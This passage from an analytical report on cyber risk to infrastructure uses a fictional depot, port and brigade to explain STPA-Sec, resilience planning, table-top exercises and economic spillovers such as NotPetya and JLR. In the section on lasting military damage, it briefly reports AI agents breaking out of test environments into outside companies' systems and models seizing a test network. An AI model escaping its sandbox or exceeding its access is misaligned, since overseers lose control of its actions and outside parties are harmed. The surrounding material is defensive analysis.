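The level controller could make the tank overflow even if it had no flaws, because a false reading could cause it to keep the pump running as designed. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented a method for identifying such cases, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec). The method is adapted from a technique for preventing accidents and is used to find commands that would be dangerous in some state of the system.

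Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, explains the four steps with a fire sprinkler:

1. Define the loss and the hazard that leads to it. The loss is a burning building, and the hazard is that nothing puts the fire out in time.
2. Draw who or what controls the hazard. A controller detects smoke and turns on the sprinkler.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. Here, the command to start the sprinkler comes too late.
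4. Ask what could cause them. An attacker might feed the controller false information, so that it does not know about the smoke.

The analysis leads to three requirements. The building needs a fire extinguisher that works without the controller, somebody has to maintain it, and managers have to make sure the maintenance gets done. A search for software flaws would not have identified any of these requirements.

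In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command that stops the depot's filling pump, they might be:

| Problem with the command | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It does not come | The tank is full and the pump keeps running | Overflow |
| It comes when it should not | The pump stops while the tank is nearly empty | Ships wait for fuel |
| It comes too early or too late | The pump stops after the fuel has passed the safe level | Overflow |
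| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The pump stays off after a fault has cleared | The depot runs out |

The finished analysis looks quite different from a scanner's report on the same depot:

| List of flaws | Requirements from STPA-Sec |
| --- | --- |
| The level controller runs outdated software | The pump must stop before the tank overflows, whatever the controller reports |
| The supplier's remote login has a weak password | Nobody can start the pump remotely unless a person at the depot agrees |
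| The operators' screen accepts data from any computer | Operators need a level gauge that works without the network |

The requirements stay valid until the depot changes how it stores or moves fuel, while the list of flaws changes with every patch and every new discovery. The depot needs both, because a technician can't use the requirements to decide which computer to patch this week.

Khan and Madnick, in *Cybersafety*, refined STPA-Sec and applied it to a small power plant with a 21-megawatt gas turbine. They found that a relay costing about $6,000 could save a generator worth about $11 million if someone attacked the device that regulates its voltage. They found no earlier detailed publication that applied STPA-Sec to a power plant or industrial control system. Their study shows that engineers can use the method on a real design, but it does not test the recommendations against attackers.

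Khan and Madnick also compare STPA-Sec with CCE. Both start from the worst outcomes, but CCE divides the system into parts early in the analysis, while STPA-Sec focuses on how the parts control one another. Khan and Madnick's diagram of controllers can include operators, managers and outside bodies, which matters because people often create the openings for attackers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Protecting our energy infrastructure* describes staff who connected USB drives and personal laptops to isolated plant networks, often because they were desperate to restart a plant that had shut down.

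### Resilience without a named attacker

CCE removes a few chosen disasters. For everything else, planners can try to make the port better able to keep working when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. NIST's guide to this work, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), sets four goals: to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. It offers objectives, techniques and design principles for meeting these goals, and organisations choose what suits their systems. Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* notes that the framework is based on the assumption that the attacker has got in or will do so.

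In 2013 Igor Linkov and colleagues proposed a simpler tool, the resilience matrix. Its columns follow a definition of resilience from the US National Academy of Sciences, which *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems* (Collier, Panwar and colleagues, 2015) quotes as the ability to plan for, absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events. Its rows are four domains: physical (equipment), information (data about the equipment), cognitive (how people understand a situation and decide what to do) and social (how people organise themselves and work with others).

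Here is how the matrix might look for the depot if its control software stopped working. A dash means the staff have nothing to write in that cell yet.

| | Plan | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Keep a spare controller | Pump by hand | Install the spare | Buy a different type of controller |
| Information | Keep an offline copy of the controller's program | Write down tank levels every hour | Check the copy before loading it | — |
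| Cognitive | Practise deciding who gets fuel first | Compare the screen with the gauge on the tank | — | Review what staff misunderstood |
| Social | Agree rationing with the navy and the air base | — | Call in the supplier's engineers | — |

The dash under "absorb" in the social row might mean that nobody has agreed who would tell haulage firms to send their lorries elsewhere. This would cause trouble after a cyber attack, a flood or a faulty update, and staff can settle it beforehand without knowing which will happen.

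Analysts can also score each cell and combine the scores. But one measurement problem that Collier and colleagues list is that the security of a whole system is not the sum of the security of its parts. Fifteen good scores could hide the depot's lack of a spare controller. Musman and Agbolosu-Amison (2014) complained that the field had no concrete way to evaluate when, or by how much, a change makes a system more resilient.

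One answer is to measure the service itself. Dwivedi argues that a claim of resilience needs a minimum acceptable level of performance and a limit on how long performance can stay below it. Suppose the depot normally delivers 500 tonnes of fuel a day. Its minimum is 250 tonnes a day, and deliveries can stay below that for no more than two days. An attack then disables the control software for six days.

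| | Without a hand pump | With a hand pump from the second day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered on day 1 | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Delivered on each of days 2 to 6 | 0 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Total shortfall | 3,000 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes |
| Days below the minimum | 6 | 1 |
| Meets the target | No | Yes |

Planners can do this calculation without identifying an attacker or a vulnerability, but they have to assume how much damage the attack does. If it also burst the main pipe, for example, the hand pump would be useless. Planners should therefore repeat the calculation for several levels of damage.

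### Objections and replies

A team can only protect against consequences it thinks of. Stuart Madnick told MIT Energy Initiative that companies often struggle to name their "crown jewels", the things they most need to protect. Khan and Madnick argue that a short list of losses is easier to check than a long list of causes. At the depot, a few people could discuss every serious loss in an afternoon, but they could never discuss every flaw. Freeman and colleagues add accidents and natural disasters as prompts, and bring in people who weren't involved in the earlier phases to help find remedies. The team may still leave out something important at the start, because CCE allows it to exclude services it does not control, such as the water supply. If the fuel company excluded mains electricity for that reason, its analysis could miss the most likely cause of all the pumps stopping.

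Engineering changes can be expensive, though Khan and Madnick's relay was not. Counting only the prices of the relay and the generator, the relay is worth buying if it lowers the chance of losing the generator by more than about 1 in 1,800 over the relay's life. Upkeep can be a bigger problem than price. At the same type of plant, a mechanical bolt had protected the turbine from spinning too fast until an updated control system replaced it with software. The bolt needed regular tests, which stressed the turbine so much that it sometimes failed. Khan and Madnick suggest bringing the bolt back, or at least considering a separate electronic device. Freeman and colleagues leave the decision to the organisation's leaders after a cost-benefit analysis, which is harder when nobody can agree on the probabilities.

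Concentrating on disasters can also draw attention away from common losses. If the port suffers 100 frauds a year at $30,000 each, it loses $3 million a year. A $90 million crane stoppage with a 2% chance each year has an expected annual cost of $1.8 million. A team using CCE would examine the cranes and ignore the frauds. CCE's developers can answer that they call it triage and designed it for threats beyond the reach of ordinary security work. The port would still need to patch its computers and check its invoices. The scoring also includes a criterion for breadth, which gives some weight to small failures that happen in many places at once. This criterion deserves more attention now that AI lets one attacker try many targets cheaply.

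Some functions have no manual fallback. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure companies have automated work that people could not do fast enough, such as some of the work of keeping a power grid stable. In 2015, attackers cut power in part of Ukraine for six hours, but staff had to operate substations by hand for months, which was possible only because the equipment still allowed it.

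A physical device can often stop a dangerous process even if nobody could run that process by hand. Stopping is enough for the fuel tank, which is safe when the pump is off, but shutting down the port's cargo software would interrupt the loading of ships. Paper lists might let the terminal move its most urgent containers, but not its usual number. To move the rest, the port has to rely on detecting an intruder early and restoring the software from a clean copy, and both can fail.

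## Military missions and the civilian systems they depend on

A port that has to work from paper lists can load only its most urgent cargo. An army that needs to ship a brigade through it has to know whether its vehicles would count as urgent and whether they could reach the quay. Military planners find out by starting from the mission and tracing everything it needs, including services that civilians run.

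### From a mission to its suppliers

Suppose an armoured brigade garrisoned inland has 14 days to board its ships. Planners divide the mission into functions, then identify the system that performs each one and the organisation that runs that system.

| Function | System | Who runs it | Longest outage the mission could absorb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bring 40 trainloads to the quay | Rail signals and timetable | National railway | 4 days |
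| Load the ships | Crane controls | Terminal company | 4 days |
| Track which vehicle goes on which ship | Cargo software | Terminal company | 14 days, if army staff keep their own lists |
| Fuel the ships | Depot pumps | Fuel company | 9 days, if fuelling takes 5 |
| Power the railway and the cranes | Electricity supply | Power company | 4 days |

The railway can move four trainloads a day and the cranes can load them at the same rate, so the work takes 10 days and leaves four days to spare. A flaw that let an attacker stop either the trains or the cranes for three days would not make the brigade late. But an attacker with a flaw in each system could stop one after the other, which could delay the brigade by six days and make it miss the deadline.

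Shared suppliers need separate attention. Suppose four functions each have a 5% chance of failing during the fortnight. If the failures are independent, the mission has an 81% chance of avoiding all of them (0.95⁴). If all the failures come from power cuts at a shared supplier, the four functions fail together and the chance is 95%. The shared supplier gives better odds in this calculation, but it also gives an enemy a single target to attack on the worst possible day.

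Military networks have the same weakness. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, watches for it in exercises. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that cloud services have let the armed forces share data much more efficiently, but have also concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on the same infrastructure.

*CSE Support to Future and Legacy DoD Systems* (2021), a Defense Department briefing hosted by the industry association NDIA, outlines how the tracing could work for a whole war plan. The army, navy and other services report flaws in weapon systems and critical infrastructure. The commands that would fight the war then use exercises and war games to find which flaws threaten their plans, and object if the proposed repairs leave too much risk. The Pentagon settles disagreements between the services and the commands.

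### Cyber table-top exercises

A cyber table top is a war game about one system and one mission. The method dates from 2014, when scanning tools were giving military customers more findings than they could handle, according to a webcast description on BrightTALK. The tools did not show which flaws could make a mission fail.

The US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, requires mission-based cyber risk assessments of its systems. Its *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) presents the cyber table top exercise as a lighter and cheaper way to do one. An operational team carries out a realistic mission on paper, an opposing team tries to stop it with cyber attacks, and a leadership team oversees the exercise. People who use the system take part alongside engineers and security specialists, according to CISA's *Cyber Table Top Facilitator* course description.

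Planners need three documents before they begin: a description of the attack surface, an analysis of which components the mission most depends on, and an assessment of the likely attackers. The exercise does not produce these, so the planners have to get them from the system's engineers. The work then has four steps:

1. Preparation. The organisers choose the teams, set the scope and define the opposing missions. The teams study the system's documents.
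2. Exercise. The opposing team presents its attacks, and the operational team works out what they would do to the mission.
3. Analysis. Participants complete a table that gives each attack's route, its effect on the mission, its likelihood and possible remedies.
4. Reporting. They rank their recommendations and prepare one briefing for technical staff and another for senior managers.

At the port, the opposing team might propose stopping the cranes through the maker's remote maintenance link. The army's loading officers might reply that most of the vehicles could drive aboard over ramps if the navy sent the right ships, leaving only ammunition for the cranes. A stopped railway would be harder to work around, since moving the tanks by road would take hundreds of heavy transporters. A flaw in the railway's timetable system could therefore matter more to the mission than a flaw in the crane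 controls that looks more severe, and a vulnerability scanner could not have shown this.

The results usually go on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact, which has the faults that Cox found in such grids. The exercise covers only the attacks that the opposing team thinks of, and it identifies those that might work without confirming that they do. The Department recommends it especially for deciding what to test, which seems the right use because testers can then try the three or four attacks that would stop the brigade. The assessment of attackers also needs frequent revision as AI improves.

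### What tests of weapon systems have found

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers had found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the major weapon programmes they tested between 2012 and 2017. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total because the tests were limited.

DOT&E's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025. It gives these verdicts on the systems for which the office had enough evidence:

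| Question | Systems judged | Yes | Partly | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the testing adequate? | 26 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Can the system carry out its missions? | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Is it reliable and practical to use? | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Would it survive an attack? | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Survival means withstanding missiles and jamming as well as hacking, but DOT&E attributes the poor results mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. Six of the twelve systems passed, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. Twelve systems are too few to establish an improvement, because six or more would pass about 12% of the time even if the true rate were still 30%.

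The larger problem is that much went unexamined. In 10 of its 28 system reports, DOT&E lacked the data to judge at least one of the last three questions in the table. Some tests excluded certain networks or subsystems from cyber attack. DOT&E had too little data to say whether the systems that the military's own hackers at US Cyber Command use for their operations would keep working under attack.

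Exercises are also limited because commanders allow test attackers to cause only controlled, low-impact disruption, since serious disruption would spoil the training. In 2019, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the skills of the Pentagon's test attackers and those of hostile states. By 2025 the test attackers were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. That could mean the defences have improved, the test attackers have fallen further behind, or both. DOT&E reported in 2022 that its earlier assessments had repeatedly supported the assumption that enemies are already inside the networks.

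Fewer people now check the tests. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and its list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. DOT&E says it merged some entries, so not all of the second fall is a loss of oversight. But GAO (2026) concluded that the staff cuts limit both how many programmes the office can oversee and how closely.

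Weapons on a fast-track procurement route that skips some of the usual steps get the least attention. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some staff at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, told GAO they feared the services might use the route to avoid testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that 18 of 40 such programmes started with unfinished technology between 2018 and 2025.

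GAO found that the most expensive weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The designers of a weapon arriving now would have had to foresee today's AI models in 2014 to allow for them. Testing late in a programme is the main chance to correct outdated design assumptions, so missing tests matter more when attackers' abilities change quickly.

The public may also learn less about the results. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports and oversight lists from its website, citing operational security. The watchdog group POGO found that the files themselves were still on the site on 17 August.

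### Access prepared for a crisis

An enemy that wanted to stop the brigade would do better to break into the railway's systems years earlier and wait, which security agencies call pre-positioning. It could not rely on finding a way in during those 14 days.

One case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against infrastructure, mostly in the United States. The group has also targeted infrastructure operators in Asia, according to Computer Weekly. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* (2024) notes that the agency co-signed an advisory about the campaign in February 2024. In a June 2026 lecture quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, NCSC head Richard Horne called it the highest-profile example of the tactic. He said that adversaries were now establishing similar footholds in British infrastructure, which could allow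 them to cause mass disruption in a conflict.

The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes that about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026). These figures do not show how many of the incidents were preparations for sabotage. The Record reported Horne as saying that the agency often stops breaches "before their intent becomes clear". The same foothold can be used for spying or sabotage.

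Spying can also be preparation for war. Horne warned that intelligence collected now will guide future missile and bomb attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026). Someone who copied the port's cargo records might learn when the brigade's ships would be at the quay, without delaying any trains.

Hidden access does not last forever, because owners replace equipment, change passwords and install patches. If a foothold has a 95% chance of surviving each month, the chance that it still works after two years is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. With three independent footholds, the chance that at least one still works is 65%, and with ten it is 97%. AI could help an attacker maintain more footholds and replace those that fail. The railway could reduce all three figures by changing passwords and rebuilding important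 computers on a schedule, even if it never found an intruder.

The NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old equipment across critical infrastructure. Five months after Horne's lecture, the agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which suggests that this may happen sooner.

Russia attacked Poland's electricity grid at the end of December 2025. Two Russian services, the FSB and the GRU, targeted two combined heat and power plants and systems that manage renewable electricity, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia's cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert*. If the attack had succeeded, about 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter. The NCSC urged British operators to act at once and plan for a severe threat.

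Poland is a NATO member and was not at war with Russia, so planners cannot assume that such attacks will begin only with the fighting. The choice of targets also complicates the tracing, because wind and solar farms are numerous, often small and usually controlled remotely. A planner who writes "power company" in the brigade's table may be overlooking dozens of sites with their own owners and maintenance firms. Horne expects larger-scale attacks if Britain is drawn into a conflict, according to Newsday.

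### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear forces depend on sensors that detect an attack and on communication links that carry orders. An unknown flaw in either could do harm even if nobody exploited it, because leaders who doubt a system may act differently.

In an invented example, a million hours of severe crisis include 100 real attacks and one false alarm from a fault, and the sensors detect every real attack. An alarm then has a 99% chance of being real (100 out of 101). If leaders believe that hackers would also fake 100 alarms in that time, their estimate falls to about 50%, even though no hacker has touched the system. Suspicion alone can therefore make a warning much less informative. But it can also make a clear screen less reassuring, because an enemy might have blanked it, and leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may feel pressure to give orders sooner.

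DOT&E tests the cyber defences of US nuclear command with Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. In a 2025 exercise, DOT&E saw measurable improvement in how defenders combined sensor data from several nuclear networks. Good test results can reduce doubt, but they cannot rule out an unknown flaw, so leaders also need independent sensors and time to check a warning.

### Could cyber attacks do lasting military damage?

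Most cyber damage is reversible because staff can restore the data and restart the machines. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could change this by letting an attacker strike again before the victim has recovered. It proposes comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Four of its five authors work at Cisco or Dreadnode, which have AI security businesses, but readers can check the argument for themselves.

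Applied to the port's cranes, a simple version is

share of time working = U / (U + R)

where U is the average number of working days before the next successful attack, and R is the number of days each repair takes. The brigade needs 10 days of crane work and has 14 days.

| Working days between attacks | Time to load with 3-day repairs | Time to load with 1-day repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 11 days | 10 days |
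| 10 | 13 days | 11 days |
| 2 | 25 days | 15 days |

If an attack stops the cranes after every two days of operation and each repair takes three days, the cranes run 40% of the time. The brigade sails 11 days late, although no single attack does permanent damage.

An attacker's ability to keep up that pace depends on whether the staff close the way in when they restore the crane software. If they leave it open, the attacker can use it again the same evening. Otherwise the attacker has to find another, which used to be expensive but could become routine if AI makes the search cheap. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with many flaws the attacker can reach, and weakest where a physical barrier of the kind that consequence-first engineering recommends stops all of them.

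The war in Ukraine is the main evidence on the other side, and Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge it. Russia tried to cripple Ukrainian communications and energy systems at the start of the 2022 invasion, but the attacks were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Later attacks had little connection with the fighting, and Russia's hackers turned mostly to collecting intelligence. Cyber attacks have helped armies elsewhere, including in Georgia in 2008 and in Venezuela, where Caracas briefly lost power during the US operation. In both cases the attacker was far stronger than the victim and relied on troops to achieve its aims.

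The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains this record with a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to worsen the other two. Hackers who hurry are more likely to be caught or to do little damage. Aiming for greater damage takes more preparation and increases the risk that the attack will spread or fail.

AI could loosen some parts of this trade-off more than others:

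| Part | What AI could make easier | What would still hold an attacker back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Studying a target, finding flaws and writing exploits | Getting a first foothold and avoiding alert defenders |
| Intensity | Attacking many targets at once and repeating the attacks | Knowledge of the physical equipment, and operators who can work by hand |
| Control | Adjusting an attack when the target changes | Predicting side effects, and knowing from outside whether the attack worked |

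The evidence is strongest for speed, because models quickly took over AISI's hardened network, though nobody was defending it. Intensity probably comes next, because one operator can run many agents, but turning off many computers is easier than damaging a turbine.

The claim about control is the most doubtful. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to preserve control by choosing targets precisely at high speed. But they judge control by whether a state can repeat an attack and whether the threat of one deters others. An AI system could meet both criteria and still disable a hospital that shares a supplier with an army base. AI agents have also broken out of test environments and into outside companies' systems, which is a reason for caution. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI removes the trade-off or only shifts it.

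Some analysts see the strongest signs of change in operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. Attackers disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations in October 2021, and about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to strengthen its defences. At a steelworks in 2022, attackers reportedly used the cameras to check that the floor was clear before causing a spill of molten metal. These cases show that such attacks can be repeated and carefully controlled. However, the first petrol station attack and the steelworks attack came before AI agents could do much hacking, so they are better evidence of what patient experts with deep access can do than of what AI can do. The petrol stations must also have reopened after the first attack, since attackers were able to disable most of them in 2023.

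AI can also speed up recovery. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 68%. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to benefit more for now. Attackers choose the time and target and need only one way in, while defenders must protect everything and get approval before letting an AI system change anything. This argument is more convincing for the port's cranes, where a patch has to wait for a maintenance stop, than for a cloud company that can update its software in an hour.

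The army and the port could change the rules of their table-top exercise to test how long the port can keep recovering from attacks. Most such exercises would end once the staff had restored the cranes. In this one, the opposing team could attack again every day until the port ran out of clean backups, spare controllers or rested technicians.

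## How a cyber disruption spreads through an economy

An attack that repeatedly stopped the port's cranes would also stop work at firms that had not been hacked. The inland car factory would run out of imported parts, and haulage firms would have nothing to carry. Together these firms can lose more than the port does, because the port's fees are a small part of the value of the goods that pass through it. A terminal might earn $300 for unloading a container of gearboxes, but without the gearboxes the factory could lose the profit on a hundred cars.

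Losses reach other firms in several ways:

- Supply: a firm cannot get something it needs, or it loses a customer.
- Shared software: one fault or attack stops many firms at once, even if they never trade with each other.
- Payments: a firm or bank that does not receive money it expected may be unable to pay others.
- Confidence: people stay away from firms and banks that they suspect are in trouble, including sound ones.

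Credit between firms can make all of these worse. In conference comments, Gofman (2020) pointed out that a firm in difficulty asks its suppliers for more time to pay and gives its own customers less. A haulage firm could run short of cash because the terminal company paid it late.

### The inoperability model

Yacov Haimes and colleagues developed a model that follows losses from one sector of an economy to the next. "Inoperability" is the share of its normal output that a sector fails to produce, from 0 (business as usual) to 1 (a complete stop). The model is

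q = A*q + c*

where q lists each sector's total inoperability, c* lists the direct damage, and A* is a table of how much of one sector's loss passes to another.

Suppose an attack directly cuts the port's output by 30%. For every 1% of output the port loses, manufacturing loses 0.4%. For every 1% manufacturing loses, the port loses a further 0.1%, because factories that make less also ship less.

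port's loss = 0.3 + 0.1 × manufacturing's loss

manufacturing's loss = 0.4 × port's loss

Substituting the second line into the first gives port loss = 0.3 + 0.04 × port loss, so the port loses 0.3 / 0.96, or about 31%. Manufacturing loses 0.4 times that, or 12.5%. The losses settle because each round is smaller than the one before, much as a break-in stops spreading below the threshold in Faghani's model.

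The percentages don't reflect the difference in size between the sectors. If the port normally produces $2 million of services a day and the region's factories produce $50 million of goods, the port loses about $0.6 million a day and the factories lose $6.25 million.

### Where the numbers come from

An early version of the model used physical connections between systems, which took enormous effort to record. *Modeling the Demand Reduction Input-Output (I-O) Inoperability Due to Terrorism* (Santos and Haimes, 2004) instead used US national accounts, which show how much each industry buys from every other. Most governments already publish such accounts.

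Using the accounts makes the model easy to fill in but changes what it measures. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a study for the Norwegian armed forces, explains that this version treats a stoppage as a fall in demand, which then passes backwards to suppliers. In the port example, 0.4 would mean that ports buy 40% of what the factories make, which they do not. The factories lose output because they cannot get parts, and the accounts do not measure that dependence.

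Planners can get a more suitable figure by asking the factories what they would lose if the port stopped. Sellevåg notes that operators know fairly well how much they depend on others, but find it hard to say how their own failure would affect their customers. Planners then have to convert the answers into numbers. The scale Sellevåg uses assigns 0.02 to "some degradation" and 0.5 to a complete stop, but these values are conventions rather than measurements.

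Sellevåg simulated how disruptions spread through an invented country with 13 sectors, including the armed forces. In one run, a 12-hour disruption to the electricity supply caused knock-on losses in other sectors that peaked 40 to 80 hours after it began. Sectors other than electricity accounted for 37% of the total loss. The armed forces lost about four times as much from a satellite outage as from the electricity outage. A ministry that ranked sectors only by their effect on the whole economy could therefore overlook the one its forces most need.

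### What the model leaves out

| Left out | What could happen at the port | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks | The car factory has ten days of parts, so a five-day stoppage costs it nothing | Too high at first, but possibly too low once the parts run out |
| Substitution | Importers switch to another port, which gains the business | Too high for the country as a whole |
| Price changes | Hauliers charge more for the longer journey | Wrong about who bears the loss |
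| Recovery time | The port reopens gradually over a month | The basic equation gives a daily loss but not how many days it lasts |

A dynamic version of the model adds a recovery rate. If the port would need 30 days to recover from a complete stop to 95% of normal output, its remaining loss shrinks by about 10% each day. An initial loss of 31% then adds up to roughly three days of normal output. Sellevåg warns that real recoveries may not follow this smooth curve, and that a long disruption could change the dependencies themselves. For that reason, users of national accounts often limit the direct damage they model to 10%, well below the port's 30%.

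The inoperability model is also linear, so it always predicts a small loss from a small shortage, although one missing gearbox can stop a factory from finishing a car. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) compared it with two other models, one of which represents critical inputs. For the blackout after Hurricane Ian in 2022, results across different data sources had a standard deviation of about $5.6 billion for the critical-input model and $49 million for the inoperability model. This lower variation does not necessarily make the inoperability model more accurate, because it counts only effects on suppliers. The study concludes that these models are better at showing which sectors depend on one another than at producing a total in dollars.

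### NotPetya and the customers of eight firms

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that looked like ransomware. It got into Ukrainian companies through widely used tax software and reached multinational firms through their Ukrainian branches. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers in ten days. Staff at its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey worked with paper documents.

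In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) measured how NotPetya affected firms it had not infected. They identified eight large listed companies that were infected, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck, and used a database of trading relationships to find 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. Using data from 2014 to 2018, they compared the change in profits at these customers and suppliers with the change at firms of similar size in the same country and industry that had no trading link to the infected companies.

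| Firms | Change in yearly profit, as a share of assets |
| --- | --- |
| All customers of the eight companies | Down 1.3 percentage points |
| Customers with one to four suppliers in the infected firm's industry | Down 2.9 points |
| Customers with five or more such suppliers | No detectable loss |
| Suppliers of the eight companies | No statistically significant change |
| Customers of the customers | No detectable loss |

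The median firm earned about 5% of its assets a year, so a fall of 1.3 percentage points is about a quarter of that. Across all the customers, the lost profit comes to $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported losing.

The ratio of four is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The standard error on the 1.3 points is 0.6, which gives a rough 95% range of $0.7 billion to $14 billion for the customers' losses. The $1.8 billion also mixes lost sales with repair costs, so it isn't quite comparable with the customers' losses. If some of the comparison firms took orders away from the affected customers, the method counts those gains as part of the customers' losses and so overstates the loss to the economy as a whole.

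Analysts usually fill in the inoperability model with data from national accounts. The model then estimates losses to suppliers, where Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect, but misses losses to customers, where they found a large one.

Most customers got through the disruption by spending their cash reserves and drawing on existing credit lines. Banks judged them riskier and charged them more interest, but Crosignani and colleagues found no significant cuts in jobs or investment. The economy was growing at the time and banks were healthy. Firms would have had more trouble if the same attack had come during a credit squeeze or had also disabled the banks.

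Some of the damage to the infected companies lasted longer. Within six months, their customers had added 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the same industries than comparable firms. In 2018, these customers were also more likely to drop the infected supplier. A port that got its cranes working again after a month might therefore still lose shipping lines the following year.

Maersk's volume fell by only 20%, and staff handled the remaining 80% by hand. The fictional port has far fewer people, but if it rehearsed, it might manage more than its most urgent cargo this way.

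### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, shut down its computers in late August 2025 after a cyberattack, and its main UK factories made nothing for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of large cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. It said the attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event to hit the country.

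Here the losses fell mainly on suppliers. JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more that supply those firms, and many could not quickly sell a part made for one car to anyone else. Some cut pay or laid off staff. The inoperability model would represent this case better than it represents NotPetya, because the suppliers did lose a customer. Planners therefore need to know what kind of firm an attack would stop, since that affects whether the losses fall mostly on its suppliers, as with a carmaker, or on those waiting for deliveries, as with a shipping company.

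JLR probably lost more from the attack than the rest of Britain combined. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put its loss at £108 million for each week without production, or £540 million over five weeks. The Centre's assumption of a straight-line recovery from 8 October to early January adds roughly £700 million. Together these come to about £1.2 billion, nearly two thirds of the total British loss, before allowing for overtime to catch up. Losses outside an attacked firm can exceed those inside it, but this case suggests they do not always do so.

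The Cyber Monitoring Centre made its estimate in October, when the recovery had barely begun, and left out foreign suppliers and dealers. The recovery date it assumed was about right, since Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack* reports that production returned to normal in the first quarter of 2026. JLR's accounts do not isolate the cost of the attack, because its revenue fell by 21% over the year for several reasons, including US tariffs and the end of some older models.

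Another assumption was that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent. If a small firm that made one essential part had gone bankrupt, the factories could have stayed shut after the computers were working again. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR once the disruption began to spread through the supply chain. Jamie MacColl, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025), thought such a rescue was unlikely to happen again, because few companies have suppliers and voters in so many constituencies. The fictional port should therefore not assume that the government would rescue it.

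A loose group of criminals first claimed responsibility for the attack. Months later, The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reported that investigators believed Russians were behind it.

### CrowdStrike and shared software

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The outage was an accident, but it shows what happens when a widely used program fails on many computers at once.

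The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasts the JLR attack, which had one main victim and harmed others through trade, with CrowdStrike's update, which disrupted thousands of firms at once, whether or not they traded with each other.

In the NotPetya data, customers of the firms that were hit had no detectable loss if they had five or more suppliers in the affected firm's industry, presumably because the other suppliers kept delivering. Having five suppliers helps much less if they all run the same security program. A car factory could ask its hauliers which dispatch software they use, and count those with the same software as one supplier when working out how many alternatives it has.

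A deliberate attack through the same route would probably be harder to recover from. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours and helped its customers repair their machines. An attacker with control of the update system could have destroyed data, timed the attack to do the most damage, and attacked again after the repairs. But suppliers guard their update systems closely, so an accidental outage is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is.

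### One bank that cannot pay

Banks pay each other through central systems such as Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs. In 2018 Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and five banks sent nearly half of it. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) used records of these payments to simulate an attack on one of the five.

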